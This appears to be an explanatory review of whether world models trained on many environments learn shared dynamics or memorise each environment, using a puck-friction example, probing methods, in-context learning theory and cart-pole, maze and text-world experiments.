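# Whether a learned world model captures shared dynamics across environments or memorises each one separately

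## The question: one set of dynamics or many

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions an agent takes in it. A robot with a world model can predict the result of a movement before making it, and a program learning a game can practise partly on its own predictions. The idea predates deep learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Earlier systems usually covered a single environment. Researchers now also train one network on many environments, with different friction, different pole lengths or different game rules. Such a network may learn one set of dynamics that holds in all of them, with a few numbers adjusted for each, or it may store a separate model of each environment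 and pick the right one. Its accuracy on the training environments does not show which it has done.

Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics well enough to support understanding, prediction or decisions. The question of shared dynamics concerns a narrower sense of the term, a model that predicts what happens next.

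Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, split such a forecast into three parts. State estimation infers the current situation, such as an object's position and speed, from recent observations. The dynamics part predicts the next state from the current one and the action. The observation model turns the new state into what the agent will see. Engineers often build these parts as an encoder, a dynamics model and a decoder. The vector passed between them, called the latent state, is the model's internal representation of the current situation. In one well-known early system described by Zidan and colleagues, the encoder compressed images of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. The decoder is optional, and many recent models predict the next latent state without generating an image.

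An environment here is one setting with fixed dynamics. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) gives the standard formal treatment of environments that differ in a few hidden parameters, θ. In its example, an agent swings bats of different weights and lengths. The next state depends on the current state, the action and θ, which stays fixed while the agent holds the same bat. The agent is not told θ, so it has to infer what it needs from the context, meaning the earlier observations and actions in the current environment. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also note that each bat could be treated as a distinct problem and solved separately, so the paper already describes both shared and separate dynamics.

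### A puck on two tables

Suppose a puck glides along a line after a push. At each step its position increases by its speed v, and friction then multiplies the speed by (1 − γ). Environment A has γ = 0.1 and environment B has γ = 0.3. After five steps, a puck launched at speed 1 has a speed of 0.59 in A and 0.17 in B. It coasts a total of 10 units in A and about 3.3 in B.

A single image of the puck looks the same on both tables. Two successive positions give its speed, and three also give the friction, because the ratio r of the latest displacement to the one before it equals 1 − γ. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar object, whose speed decays at a rate set by a hidden drag. A network they trained to estimate the drag from short image sequences recovered it almost exactly when the object was gliding freely, so those sequences contain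 the information a world model would need to infer the drag.

Under the hypothesis of separate models, the network stores two transition rules and a selector:

v′ = 0.9v if r > 0.8; otherwise v′ = 0.7v.

Under the hypothesis of shared dynamics, it stores one rule and infers the friction:

γ̂ = 1 − r, and then v′ = (1 − γ̂)v.

The estimate γ̂ is a simple dynamics code, an internal summary of which dynamics are in force. The selector needs nothing so fine, only a label for the table. (Wang and colleagues distinguish two matching uses of context, environment recognition and environment learning.)

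Both versions predict A and B without error, and so do infinitely many others. Consider

v′ = [r + c(r − 0.9)(r − 0.7)]v

for any number c. The added term vanishes when r is 0.9 and when r is 0.7, which are the only values that occur in training if the observations are exact. Setting c = 0 gives the shared rule, and any other value gives a rule that agrees with it on both tables and nowhere else. A network with enough capacity can represent any member of this family as well as the two-rule version, and more data from A and B would never tell them apart. Wu, Li and Wang (2018), in *Learning Shared Dynamics with Meta-World Models*, saw the difficulty early: a network may have enough capacity to treat every training environment's dynamics as different, even inside a single model.

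Training error does expose another kind of failure, which is averaging across environments. In *LeMémoire*, Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026) point out that if a predictor trained with squared error cannot tell the environments apart, it learns the average over those that fit its inputs. If A and B supply the same speeds equally often, a network that reads only the current speed will learn v′ = 0.8v, which is wrong on both tables. To fix this, they give the model a memory of past transitions from the current environment, which it uses to compute a dynamics code for its predictor. Good predictions in both A and B therefore show that the network has used the context, but not whether it extracted a label or a quantity.

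The two hypotheses are less distinct than their formulas suggest. Let s be 1 on table A and 0 on table B. We can then write the stored pair as v′ = (0.7 + 0.2s)v, which looks like one rule with a parameter. It still counts as separate models because s takes only two values and, in a real network, different weights may compute the result for each value. The question is therefore how much computation the network reuses across environments, and whether its internal representation varies smoothly with the physics.

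The answer determines what the model will predict in a new environment, because all these rules can give different predictions once γ takes a new value. This matters to Zhu's case for general-purpose agents, which is that they should acquire reusable knowledge of physics and adapt it instead of needing a new model for every kitchen and warehouse. The answer also determines whether a tool for reading the network's internal states is reliable outside the environment it was built in. Suppose an engineer builds a decoder that reads the puck's speed from the latent state in A. If the network stores speed differently in B, the decoder will still return a number there, but the number will be wrong.

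### Partial sharing

In Wang and colleagues' formula for an environment-specific world model, each of the three parts has its own environment label. Each label can be kept or dropped independently, which gives eight combinations, from full separation to full sharing. State estimation for the puck may well be the same for both tables, because the difference between successive positions gives the speed whatever the friction. The same network could still hold two rules for how the puck slows down. Describing the whole model as shared or separate can therefore miss differences between its parts.

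Engineers have deliberately built several of the mixed cases. *MoRE* (2026), a robotic world model for materials that range from rigid to deformable, combines a shared state with separate rules. It encodes the scene and action into one vector, and a router then selects one of several expert dynamics models at each predicted step. *WorldWeave* (2026), a navigation system, does the reverse. Each task keeps its own form of state, but one transition model serves them all by using a shared code for how the state has changed. For the puck, that would be like recording speed in metres per second on one table and feet per second on the other, with a single friction rule that works in either unit. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) combines shared and separate parts within the dynamics model. Expert networks handle what is specific to a task, and one further network, active for every task, captures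 what the tasks have in common.

In these systems, the architecture at least partly determines whether dynamics are shared. An ordinary network trained on a pool of environments has no such built-in structure, and any of the same arrangements could form in its weights. Even a design that forces one part to be shared needs checking, as the 2018 meta-world model by Wu and colleagues shows. This early attempt to make a network share dynamics uses one memory network to predict the next latent state in every environment, and a separate vision network for each environment to translate between images and latent states. They trained it on the video game Pong paired with one of five altered versions: transposed, mirrored, colour-inverted, or with the halves of the screen swapped sideways or vertically. An additional penalty pushed the latent states of the altered game towards the same average and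 spread as those of the original.

Wu and colleagues realised that one memory network could still hold two separate sets of dynamics if the two vision networks represented the games' states differently. To check, they encoded a frame of one game with its own vision network, decoded the result with the other game's, and compared the picture with the true corresponding frame from that other game. When the training batches contained matching moments from both games, the picture was nearly as accurate as an ordinary reconstruction for all five versions. With unmatched batches, the results were slightly worse for four versions and poor for the vertical swap, where a paddle can leave the top of the screen and reappear at the bottom.

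This is good evidence of a common state representation. It is also fair evidence of a common rule, because a memory network that receives the same latent state, history and action must return the same prediction, whichever game they came from. But all five versions redraw one game whose physics never changes, so nothing in them corresponds to γ. When two environments behave differently, the network must represent that difference internally, and crossing the decoders cannot show whether it does so with a parameter or a switch.

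### Probes, R² and interventions

The usual way to find out what an ordinary network has learned is to train a probe, a small decoder that reads a known quantity from the frozen network's internal states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of the latent state, plus a constant. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the name and much of the method go back to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2017. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a world model that learns from pixels, fits both linear and non-linear probes to the model's latent states to see which physical quantities they can recover. For the puck, one would fit the weights using latent states and true speeds recorded in environment A. One could then test the same weights in B, which is called cross-environment decoding. Simple probes are easier to interpret, because a powerful probe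 may compute the quantity itself from other information in the latent state. But a linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because the network may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

R² is the usual score for a probe that reads a continuous quantity. It compares the probe's squared errors with those of a dull competitor that always guesses the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

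where yᵢ are the true values, ŷᵢ the probe's readings and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean scores below 0. Negative scores do turn up in practice. When Tan and colleagues read contact force from models trained on real robot recordings, a model that received force and also learned to predict it scored 0.88 on new tasks, while one that received force and predicted only visual features scored −0.16. R² also punishes a constant offset severely. If the true speeds are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe reads 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect and R² is −5. Anyone who carries a probe from one environment to another has to keep that in mind, since a very poor score can come from a shift that one added constant would repair.

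A probe with a high R² shows that a quantity is present in the latent state, but not that the network uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend treating probes as a source of hypotheses and testing those by other means. Tan and colleagues found that probe accuracy and forecast accuracy can disagree in either direction. In one of their models, a linear probe read drag poorly in stretches dominated by contact and better, but still imperfectly, during glides, yet the model's forecast glide distances fell with drag at almost exactly the true rate. Drag could be read almost perfectly from another model on the same glides, but that model forecast that objects with more drag would travel further. These were small models of a two-dimensional world, but the second case shows that a quantity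 can be readable from a model whose dynamics are wrong.

An intervention directly tests whether the network uses the information a probe reads. The researcher changes the internal state and checks whether the predictions change as expected. Barez and colleagues describe three common forms: deleting the direction along which a probe reads a quantity, pushing the state along that direction, and copying part of the state from one input into the processing of another. With the puck, one could shift the latent state until the speed probe reads 1 instead of 2. If the network uses that direction, its next predicted speed should drop from 1.8 to 0.9 in A. Making the same shift in B, where the prediction should drop from 1.4 to 0.7, tests whether the dynamics there use the same direction for speed. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot control networks, treats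 this as the last of three separate tests: whether a probe works on data like its training data, whether it still works without retraining when the inputs change, and whether the network responds when someone moves its state along the probe's direction. If deleting a direction changes nothing, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

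## What theory predicts about sharing and memorising

Two rules for two tables and one rule with adjustable friction fit the training data equally well, so something other than accuracy on that data must determine which of them a network learns. Theorists have looked at the number and variety of the environments, the length of the context, the length of training, and the kinds of solution that gradient descent reaches most easily. (Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error.)

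### Recognising an environment or learning it

Wang and colleagues give a formula for each of their two uses of context. Let q be the recent observations and actions that fix the current state, C the longer context and o′ the next observation. A model that relies on environment recognition predicts

p(o′ | q, C) = Σₑ p(e | q, C) · pₑ(o′ | q).

The sum runs over the N training environments. Each term multiplies the probability that the model is in that environment by the prediction of the model stored for it. The context changes only the probabilities, not the stored models. After a few slides on table A, the puck's model gives A a probability close to 1 and predicts v′ = 0.9v.

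When the context is short or noisy, the model can keep weight on more than one rule. On a new table with γ = 0.2, a model that splits its weight evenly between A and B forecasts 0.8v on average, which is correct even though it has no rule for γ = 0.2. At γ = 0.22, a longer context would shift the weight to B and the forecast to 0.7v. A correct forecast halfway between two training environments is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a shared law.

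Environment learning has no sum over environments:

p(o′ | q, C) = p(q, o′ | C) / p(q | C).

The model estimates from the context alone how often o′ follows q. Wang and colleagues then derive an upper limit on the error of each method in a new environment. They measure error by total variation distance, which is 0 when two probability forecasts are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For a context of T steps,

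recognition error ≤ min[ α(N − 1) / (3√T), D ] + B

learning error ≤ √( 2·O·S·A·log(4O/δ) / T ).

The first term in the recognition bound is the error from picking the wrong environment. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the context gets longer. The factor α is at least 1 and is large when two environments are nearly identical but differ sharply in a few situations. D, the largest distance between any two training environments, caps the first term because confusing two environments cannot add more error than the difference between them.

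B is the best-matching error, the distance from the new environment to the closest stored model, and it does not depend on T. On a table with γ = 0.2, a model that has converged to either stored rule is wrong by 0.1v at every step, whether it has been given ten slides or ten thousand.

The learning bound has no such remainder. Its numerator grows instead with O, S and A, the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, because the model needs enough examples of each combination of state and action to estimate what follows. This bound holds with probability 1 − δ once T exceeds 4S²A² log(4SA/δ). The proofs assume that O, S and A are finite, that the model always has access to the current state, and that the context samples every state and action equally often.

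In the training environments, B is close to zero once the stored models are accurate, so the comparison depends on the remaining terms. Only the recognition bound depends on the number of environments, N, and only the learning bound depends on their size. Having more environments, or simpler ones, should therefore favour learning. With 10 states, 10 observations, 2 actions, δ = 0.05 and α = 1.5, the learning bound is lower than the recognition term once there are more than about 100 training environments. With 20 states and 20 observations, the threshold rises to about 220. If D is tiny, the environments differ so little that a model that ignores the context already does well.

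Wang and colleagues also expect long training to favour recognition. Early on, the stored models are poor, so B is large even in the training environments and the network does better by learning from context. Learning from context loses this advantage as the stored models improve.

These comparisons are between upper bounds, so the method with the lower bound may still have the higher error. The proof shows that the recognition bound can be very loose. Before the last simplification, the chance of choosing a particular wrong environment falls exponentially with T. Suppose each step supplies 0.1 units of evidence against that environment (in natural-log units) and α is about 1. After 100 steps, the error from confusing the two environments is about 0.00001, while the simplified bound allows 0.033. Recognition may therefore have the lower error in the training environments well past the crossover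 that the bounds suggest. The cart-pole and maze experiments in the same paper broadly agree with the direction of the predictions, but the formulas are too loose to give an exact number of environments.

### A third possibility

The split between recognition and learning does not separate learning that uses shared dynamics from memorising within the context. In the proof, the model learns an environment by counting, which requires no knowledge of physics. It estimates the probability of observation o after state s and action a as n(s, a, o) / n(s, a), the number of times o followed s and a in the context divided by the number of times s and a occurred together. Wang and colleagues describe environment learning as, at minimum, "an in-context memorizer".

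Suppose the puck's speed is rounded to the nearest tenth, and the context shows a puck slowing from 1.0 to 0.9. A model with the friction law can infer γ = 0.1 from that one step and predict what happens at every other speed. A model that counts transitions learns only what follows a speed of 1.0. Its learning bound grows with the number of states because an observation in one state carries no information about any other.

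| | What the weights hold | What the context supplies | New table with γ = 0.2 | Speed not yet seen in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored models | A rule for each training table | Which table this is | Wrong once the model settles on a stored rule | Correct on a training table |
| Shared law | One rule with friction as a parameter | The friction | Correct | Correct |
| Learning afresh | A procedure for counting | Each transition separately | Correct for speeds already seen | No basis for a forecast |

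Real networks can fall between these rows. For example, a network that smooths its counts across neighbouring speeds is partway between counting and learning a law.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found the first and third possibilities in the same small network. They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own randomly drawn table of transition probabilities, so the chains had no dynamics in common.

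With few chains, the network learned to retrieve stored tables. It averaged information about neighbouring pairs of states into a summary vector that identified the chain, and a later layer combined this vector with the current state to make the prediction. When the researchers replaced the summary vector for a sequence from chain A with one from chain B, the predictions followed B's table. With many chains, the network instead located earlier occurrences of the current state in the context and averaged what had come next, which amounts to counting transitions. This method also worked on chains that were not in the training data.

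Good prediction in a new environment therefore rules out pure recognition, but it does not show that the model has learned a shared law. The model could instead be counting, and distinguishing the two requires testing it in states that the context has not covered.

### How a model that generalises can come to memorise

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same choice in terms of what a network assumes about the possible tasks. All their training tasks use one function f and differ only in its parameters w. They compare a trained network with two ideal predictors:

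M(next | past) = Σ p(w | past) · f_w(next | past), summed over the training values of w

G(next | past) = ∫ p(w | past) · f_w(next | past) dw, over the whole distribution that w came from.

For the puck, the memorising predictor M allows only frictions of 0.1 and 0.3, while the generalising predictor G allows every friction in the range the tables were drawn from. What G does depends on f. In one setting, the network predicts draws from an urn of coloured balls, and G amounts to counting colours with a small correction, which resembles learning afresh. In another, the network has to continue a noisy linear relationship, and G applies a shared law whose coefficients it fits to the examples in the context.

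M also uses the same f for every task. A network that behaves like M may hold a separate rule for each environment, or one rule and a list of permitted settings. Both kinds of network would make the same forecasts on the puck's tables, including the same mistakes at γ = 0.2. "Memorising" in this literature means relying on a finite list of tasks, and the term doesn't specify how much computation the network reuses across them. Failure in a new environment therefore does not prove that the network holds separate rules.

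Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a contest between fit and simplicity. After n training sequences, the log of the odds for M against G is

b·n^(1−a)·ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much better M fits the training data than G, and ΔK is how much more complex M is than G. The constants a (between 0 and 1) and b describe how quickly the network learns from data, and a third constant, inside ΔK, sets how heavily complexity counts. All three are fitted to trained networks. Complexity is estimated by writing out the code and data that each predictor needs and measuring how small a file-compression program can make them.

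Early in training n is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network behaves like G. M has the lower training loss because it knows the exact list of tasks, and as n grows this advantage outweighs its complexity. A network that generalised well can then start to fail on new tasks while its training loss continues to improve. More tasks delay the switch for two reasons: M's list gets longer, which raises ΔK, and the list covers the range more densely, which lowers ΔL. Setting the odds to even gives the switching time,

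n* = (ΔK / (b·ΔL))^(1/(1−a)).

If a is 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL makes the switch come four times later. The formula closely matched the outputs of trained transformers, with a mean R² of 0.97 in the linear task. Wider networks memorised more readily, and their fits had a smaller penalty on complexity. This close fit is strong evidence about behaviour on sequences like those in training, but weaker evidence about mechanism, since the complexity of a compressed program may differ from the difficulty of building the same predictor out of network weights.

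*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports that, in a simpler system, further training raised the loss on new tasks when there were 10 training tasks but steadily lowered it when there were 100. Researchers disagree about whether enough variety in the training data prevents memorising for good. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than about 7,000 chains, their network would never switch to stored tables. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, although their formula allows an unlimited delay if ΔL shrinks to zero.

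Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a different explanation, in which a generalising model has only partly learned the memorising solution, so the two solutions do not compete. They studied kernel machines, whose internal features stay fixed during training, on a linear task like the one above. These models learn the memorising solution in stages, from simple components to complicated ones. They first predict from the average training task. Next they learn a component that depends only on the average and spread of the tasks, and at this stage their predictions nearly match those of the generalising solution. Later components reflect finer statistical details of the training set and move the predictions towards individual training tasks.

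The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. Turnbull and Simon picked four tasks in three dimensions, balanced so that they averaged zero and spread equally in every direction. Their model generalised almost perfectly and had not memorised the tasks after a billion samples. They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks. A transformer trained on an ordinary random set memorised it, but one trained on a set adjusted to match the symmetry and tail weight of a normal distribution more closely generalised throughout training. They worked only with linear regression, so the exact statistics may not carry over to physical environments. Still, anyone choosing training environments has reason to look at how the friction values are spread as well as how many there are.

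For world models, ΔL may be the most useful quantity in these accounts. A memorising model has an advantage because it needs less context. It only has to distinguish γ = 0.1 from γ = 0.3, while a generalising model has to estimate γ precisely. If observations are exact, three positions determine the puck's friction, and both models predict equally well from then on. The pressure to memorise should therefore be weak when the context quickly determines the parameters, and stronger when contexts are short or observations are noisy.

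### Counting what the network must store

Another reason to expect sharing is that it can require less storage. If one transition rule takes R numbers to specify and the environments differ in k parameters, storing N separate rules takes NR numbers, while storing one shared rule and each environment's parameters takes R + Nk. With R = 10,000 and k = 4, 100 environments need a million numbers if stored separately and 10,400 if they share a rule. A model that infers the parameters from context stores only the rule and an inference procedure, so its storage does not grow with N.

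The saving depends on k being much smaller than R, which holds for pucks with different frictions but not for Gibson and colleagues' random chains. Each chain's table has 90 free numbers (ten rows of ten probabilities, with each row summing to one), and there is no shorter description. At the estimated limit of 7,000 chains, the network would have to encode 630,000 numbers. Gibson and colleagues attribute this limit to the capacity of the memorising circuit, and an analysis of individual chains suggested that above the limit the network could not reliably store any of them.

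But the counting circuit, which generalises, first appeared at about 94 chains, or 8,460 numbers, far fewer than the network had room to memorise. Gibson and colleagues argue that this lower threshold arises because whichever circuit starts predicting well first receives more of the subsequent training, and the other stalls. When they slowed the learning of the counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by giving the network the chain's identity as an input, it rose about tenfold. Between the two thresholds, the network counted first and memorised later. A large network may thus have ample space for separate models and still share, or the reverse, depending on which solution is easier to learn. The second experiment also suggests that giving a world model explicit environment labels could make it more likely to store environments separately, though nobody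 has shown this for physical dynamics with these methods.

### What gradient descent tends to find

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". In these, the network computes one concept in several disconnected ways, each used in a different context (fractured), and things that should be independent interfere with each other (entangled). If this is right, a network trained on many tables could hold several versions of the friction law even though one would be enough.

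Their main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the activity of every hidden unit can also be displayed as an image. One network that drew a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers took an equivalent layered version of this network, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two skulls looked identical, but the networks produced them differently. In the original, the hidden units' images were symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and changing a single weight could widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the retrained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture.

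The left and right halves of the skull are a fair analogy for two environments with the same law, and comparing the networks shows that identical outputs can come from very different degrees of reuse. But this is weak evidence about what large networks do, because each network learned only one picture and the original came from a long history of human selection. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on many skulls would discover symmetry, and leave the question open. Their examples from language models are suggestive at best. In three trials of each, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but better coverage in the training data could have fixed the answers without giving the model a single way of adding that it uses for all objects.

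Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each combination of the five outputs had its own symbol, so the symbols themselves did not reveal the five parts. A network could track every joint combination of hidden states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's internal states, and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Networks four times as wide gave similar results, so lack of space does not explain why the networks represented the processes separately.

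The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking. The transformers still compressed their states to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At high noise, they later used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. Older recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent tendency. This is good evidence that gradient descent favours separating independent parts, at least early in training and in small transformers.

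The result from Shai and colleagues contradicts the skull experiment less directly than it first appears to. They tested whether a network represents independent processes separately, while the question about shared dynamics is whether a network uses a single computation for what its environments have in common. Three of their five processes were of the same type. The network represented each in its own subspace, but it could have updated those three subspaces with one shared rule or with three separate ones. The five processes also ran all at once, whereas a world model receives data from one environment at a time. For a puck, their result makes it more likely that position, speed and friction occupy separate directions in the latent state, but it is little evidence about whether the rule that combines them is the same on both tables.

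Gradient descent does not inevitably produce fracture. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of the researchers behind the skull experiment, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden activity of the first, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. Under this penalty, networks that drew a butterfly developed visibly more regular hidden units. The penalty also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. Without it, a typical transformer fitted the training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve unseen examples. With the penalty, a typical run solved them in about a twelfth as many steps.

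In this task, the transformer went from memorising to generalising as training continued, the opposite of what happened in the mixtures of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula explains part of the difference. The general rule for division fits the training examples as well as a memorised list does, so ΔL is zero and only the preference for simplicity remains. The formula does not explain why the transformer memorised the answers first.

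## Prediction in environments the model has not seen

Separate rules memorised for each table and a single shared rule give the same predictions for the puck on both training tables, so the natural next step is to test the network on a third table. How well this test distinguishes the two possibilities depends on the new table's friction and on how far ahead the network has to predict.

At friction γ = 0.2, halfway between the training tables, an equal mixture of the two stored rules predicts the same next speed as the shared rule, 0.8 times the current speed. With weight w on table A's rule, the mixture predicts 0.7 + 0.2w times the current speed, so for every friction between 0.1 and 0.3, some mixture predicts the next step exactly.

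The shared and stored rules can give different predictions in a rollout, where the model predicts many steps ahead using its own predictions as inputs. After ten steps, the shared rule leaves the puck with 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 of its starting speed. If a network with the two stored rules runs each one forward separately and averages the results, it gets (0.9¹⁰ + 0.7¹⁰)/2 = 0.188, about 75% too fast. The difference in speed is largest at ten steps and then shrinks, because the puck comes to rest under every rule. After fifty steps, the speeds would be almost the same, but the distance travelled would still differ. The puck glides 5 units in total under the shared rule and 6.7 on average under the stored ones. A rollout cannot distinguish the shared rule from a network that averages its two rules at every step and feeds the average back in, because that network also predicts exactly 0.8¹⁰.

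At γ = 0.5, the shared rule predicts that half the speed remains after one step, but no weighted average of 0.9 and 0.7 can fall below 0.7. Extrapolation (testing outside the training range) is therefore a stronger test of whether dynamics are shared than interpolation (testing between the training environments). Interpolation is a weak test, and long rollouts are also stronger.

By this standard, published tests vary a good deal in difficulty. *OneWorld* (2026) tests a world model at physical values midway between training values, the equivalent of γ = 0.2. *DreamSAC* (2026) trains on the lower 80% of a range of body masses, joint damping and friction, and tests on the top 20%, so the test values lie beyond the training range by at most a quarter of its width. The paper concludes from its model's better results that the model has learned the functional form of the dynamics, but a smooth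 curve fitted to the training values could also stay fairly accurate over that distance.

In *Semigroup-JEPA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a model much further outside its training range. They trained it on falling shapes with gravity drawn from a narrow range around 4, then tested it on 44-frame rollouts at 25 gravity values from −2, which pulls objects upwards, to 10. For squares, its average errors in position, velocity and rotation were 31–48% lower than those of DINO-WM, an earlier world model. The model received the value of gravity as an input, so the experiment tested its transition rule, not its ability to infer gravity from context. The test is demanding, but a model could have errors this much lower than another's and still have learned the wrong law.

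Small errors accumulate over long rollouts. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of network on simple simulated physics and other tasks. One of them, which computes each state only from the state before it, started with a low error that grew exponentially with the length of the rollout. A model that has learned a shared law slightly inaccurately can therefore make large errors in long rollouts. For a spinning object, however, the error fell as the rollout got longer, probably because the object came to rest, as the puck does.

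### Cart-poles

Wang and colleagues tested environments whose physics differs. A cart-pole is a simulated cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright, and they varied gravity, the mass of the cart, and the mass and length of the pole. They drew these settings from two ranges, a narrow one close to the standard cart-pole and a wider one that excludes the narrow one. They trained one network on the standard cart-pole alone, and two others on 4 and 16 environments from both ranges. They trained two more on 8,000 environments each, one using only the narrow range and the other using both. Every network received 25.6 million time steps of data, so the differences between them come from the variety of the environments.

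The network trained on one environment could not adapt to new ones. The network trained on four predicted those four well and new ones much worse, as would happen if it were recognising environments. Training on sixteen environments from both ranges gave about the same performance as training on 8,000 from the narrow range, and far worse performance than training on 8,000 from both. With short contexts, the four-environment network did better than the network trained on 8,000, which pulled ahead only after more than ten steps of context.

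The researchers also tested a copy of the four-environment network saved early in training. It predicted the four training environments less well than the finished network did, but it was considerably better on new cart-poles. This is the drift towards memorising that Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts, here in a physical task. It is unclear whether the early network had learned a rough shared law or made blander predictions that were less wrong across environments in general.

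Wang and colleagues' most informative comparison accounts for how densely the training environments cover the range. For each of 130 unseen cart-poles, they predicted its motion with the true physics of every training environment in turn and recorded the smallest error, which is the best-matching error from the recognition bound. They compared this with the network's actual error after more than 100 steps of context. For the network with four training environments, the largest errors lay close to the line where the two errors are equal, as the bound implies. With more training environments, the largest errors moved below that line.

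That is good evidence that the network does not choose a single stored case, but weaker evidence that it does not blend several, because a blend can predict better than any of the cases in it, as the puck's mixture does at γ = 0.2. The 8,000 environments vary in four parameters, so they cover the space about as finely as a grid with nine or ten values of each. A network that blended neighbouring cases would therefore have plenty of them to use. The network could also be learning each cart-pole from scratch, using the context.

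### Mazes and houses

In Wang and colleagues' second set of experiments, a camera on wheels moves through randomly generated mazes, and the network predicts the next image. The mazes differ in layout, wall textures, objects and scale, and the camera's height and field of view vary. One network trained on 128 mazes and another on 32,000, each with 320 million frames split into recordings of 10,000 frames. A third also trained on 32,000 mazes and 320 million frames, but in recordings of 100 frames. Image accuracy is measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in squared error.

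| Training data | Seen mazes, 10,000 frames of context | Unseen mazes, 1 frame | Unseen mazes, 10 frames | Unseen mazes, 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes, long recordings | 26.00 | 17.54 | 19.43 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 25.05 | 16.37 | 21.24 | 24.65 |
| 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 20.48 | 18.45 | 19.24 | 20.31 |

With the longest context, moving to unseen mazes nearly tripled the squared error of the 128-maze network but raised that of the 32,000-maze network by only 9%. The 128-maze network was slightly better in seen mazes and much worse in unseen ones. The bottom row shows why the gap between seen and unseen environments can be misleading. The gap there is tiny, but the network predicts poorly in both, and a network that ignored its surroundings altogether would have no gap.

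These results are strong evidence of environment learning. They are weaker evidence about shared dynamics, because mazes differ mostly in where the walls are, and the network cannot use a law of motion to predict what lies round an unexplored corner. It has to remember what it has seen. Some shared knowledge of how a turn changes the view probably helps as well, since ten frames are far too few to map a maze but give more than half of the improvement that 10,000 frames give. However, those ten frames also reveal the textures and the camera's field of view, which could account for some of that improvement.

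Longer rollouts did not widen the gap between the networks for the mazes, although they do for the puck. With 10,000 frames of context, the 32,000-maze network led by 3.3 decibels when predicting one frame ahead but by only 1.1 when predicting eight. With ten frames of context, it was behind at eight frames. In the failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the predicted images blurred and the errors then compounded, which can hide a difference in what two networks have learned about the environment.

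Wang and colleagues also shuffled 20% or 50% of the observations in the context while leaving the actions in place. This reduced the 32,000-maze network's performance more than the 128-maze network's. The result makes sense if the 128-maze network mainly recognises mazes, since it can identify a familiar maze from a few frames in any order. A network working out a new maze needs to know which movement led to which view. It needs this whether it infers a law from the context or stores each transition, so the shuffle cannot distinguish between the two.

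To test a larger change of scene, the researchers trained the maze networks further on recordings from ProcTHOR, a simulator of furnished houses, and tested them in unseen houses. With 5,000 house recordings and 1,000 frames of context, the network that had started on 32,000 mazes scored 21.89 decibels, compared with 20.94 for the one that had started on 128 mazes and 19.74 for one with no maze training. At 10,000 frames of context, the 128-maze network fell to 16.46, while the 32,000-maze network scored 22.04. With 40,000 house recordings, the benefit of starting on the 32,000 mazes shrank from about two decibels to half a decibel at 1,000 frames. The 32,000-maze network probably reused a method of building up knowledge of a place from a long context, more than a law of motion.

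### Text worlds

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a bolder claim about text environments, concluding that their world model had captured transferable dynamics and had not memorised particular layouts. They trained two language models, with about seven and eight billion parameters, to predict the next description of the scene from the history and the agent's latest action. In ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks, more than 99% of the predictions matched the true description exactly. They then tried rooms with new layouts and, as a harder test, new types of room. In both, agents that acted inside the world model succeeded about as often as agents in the real game.

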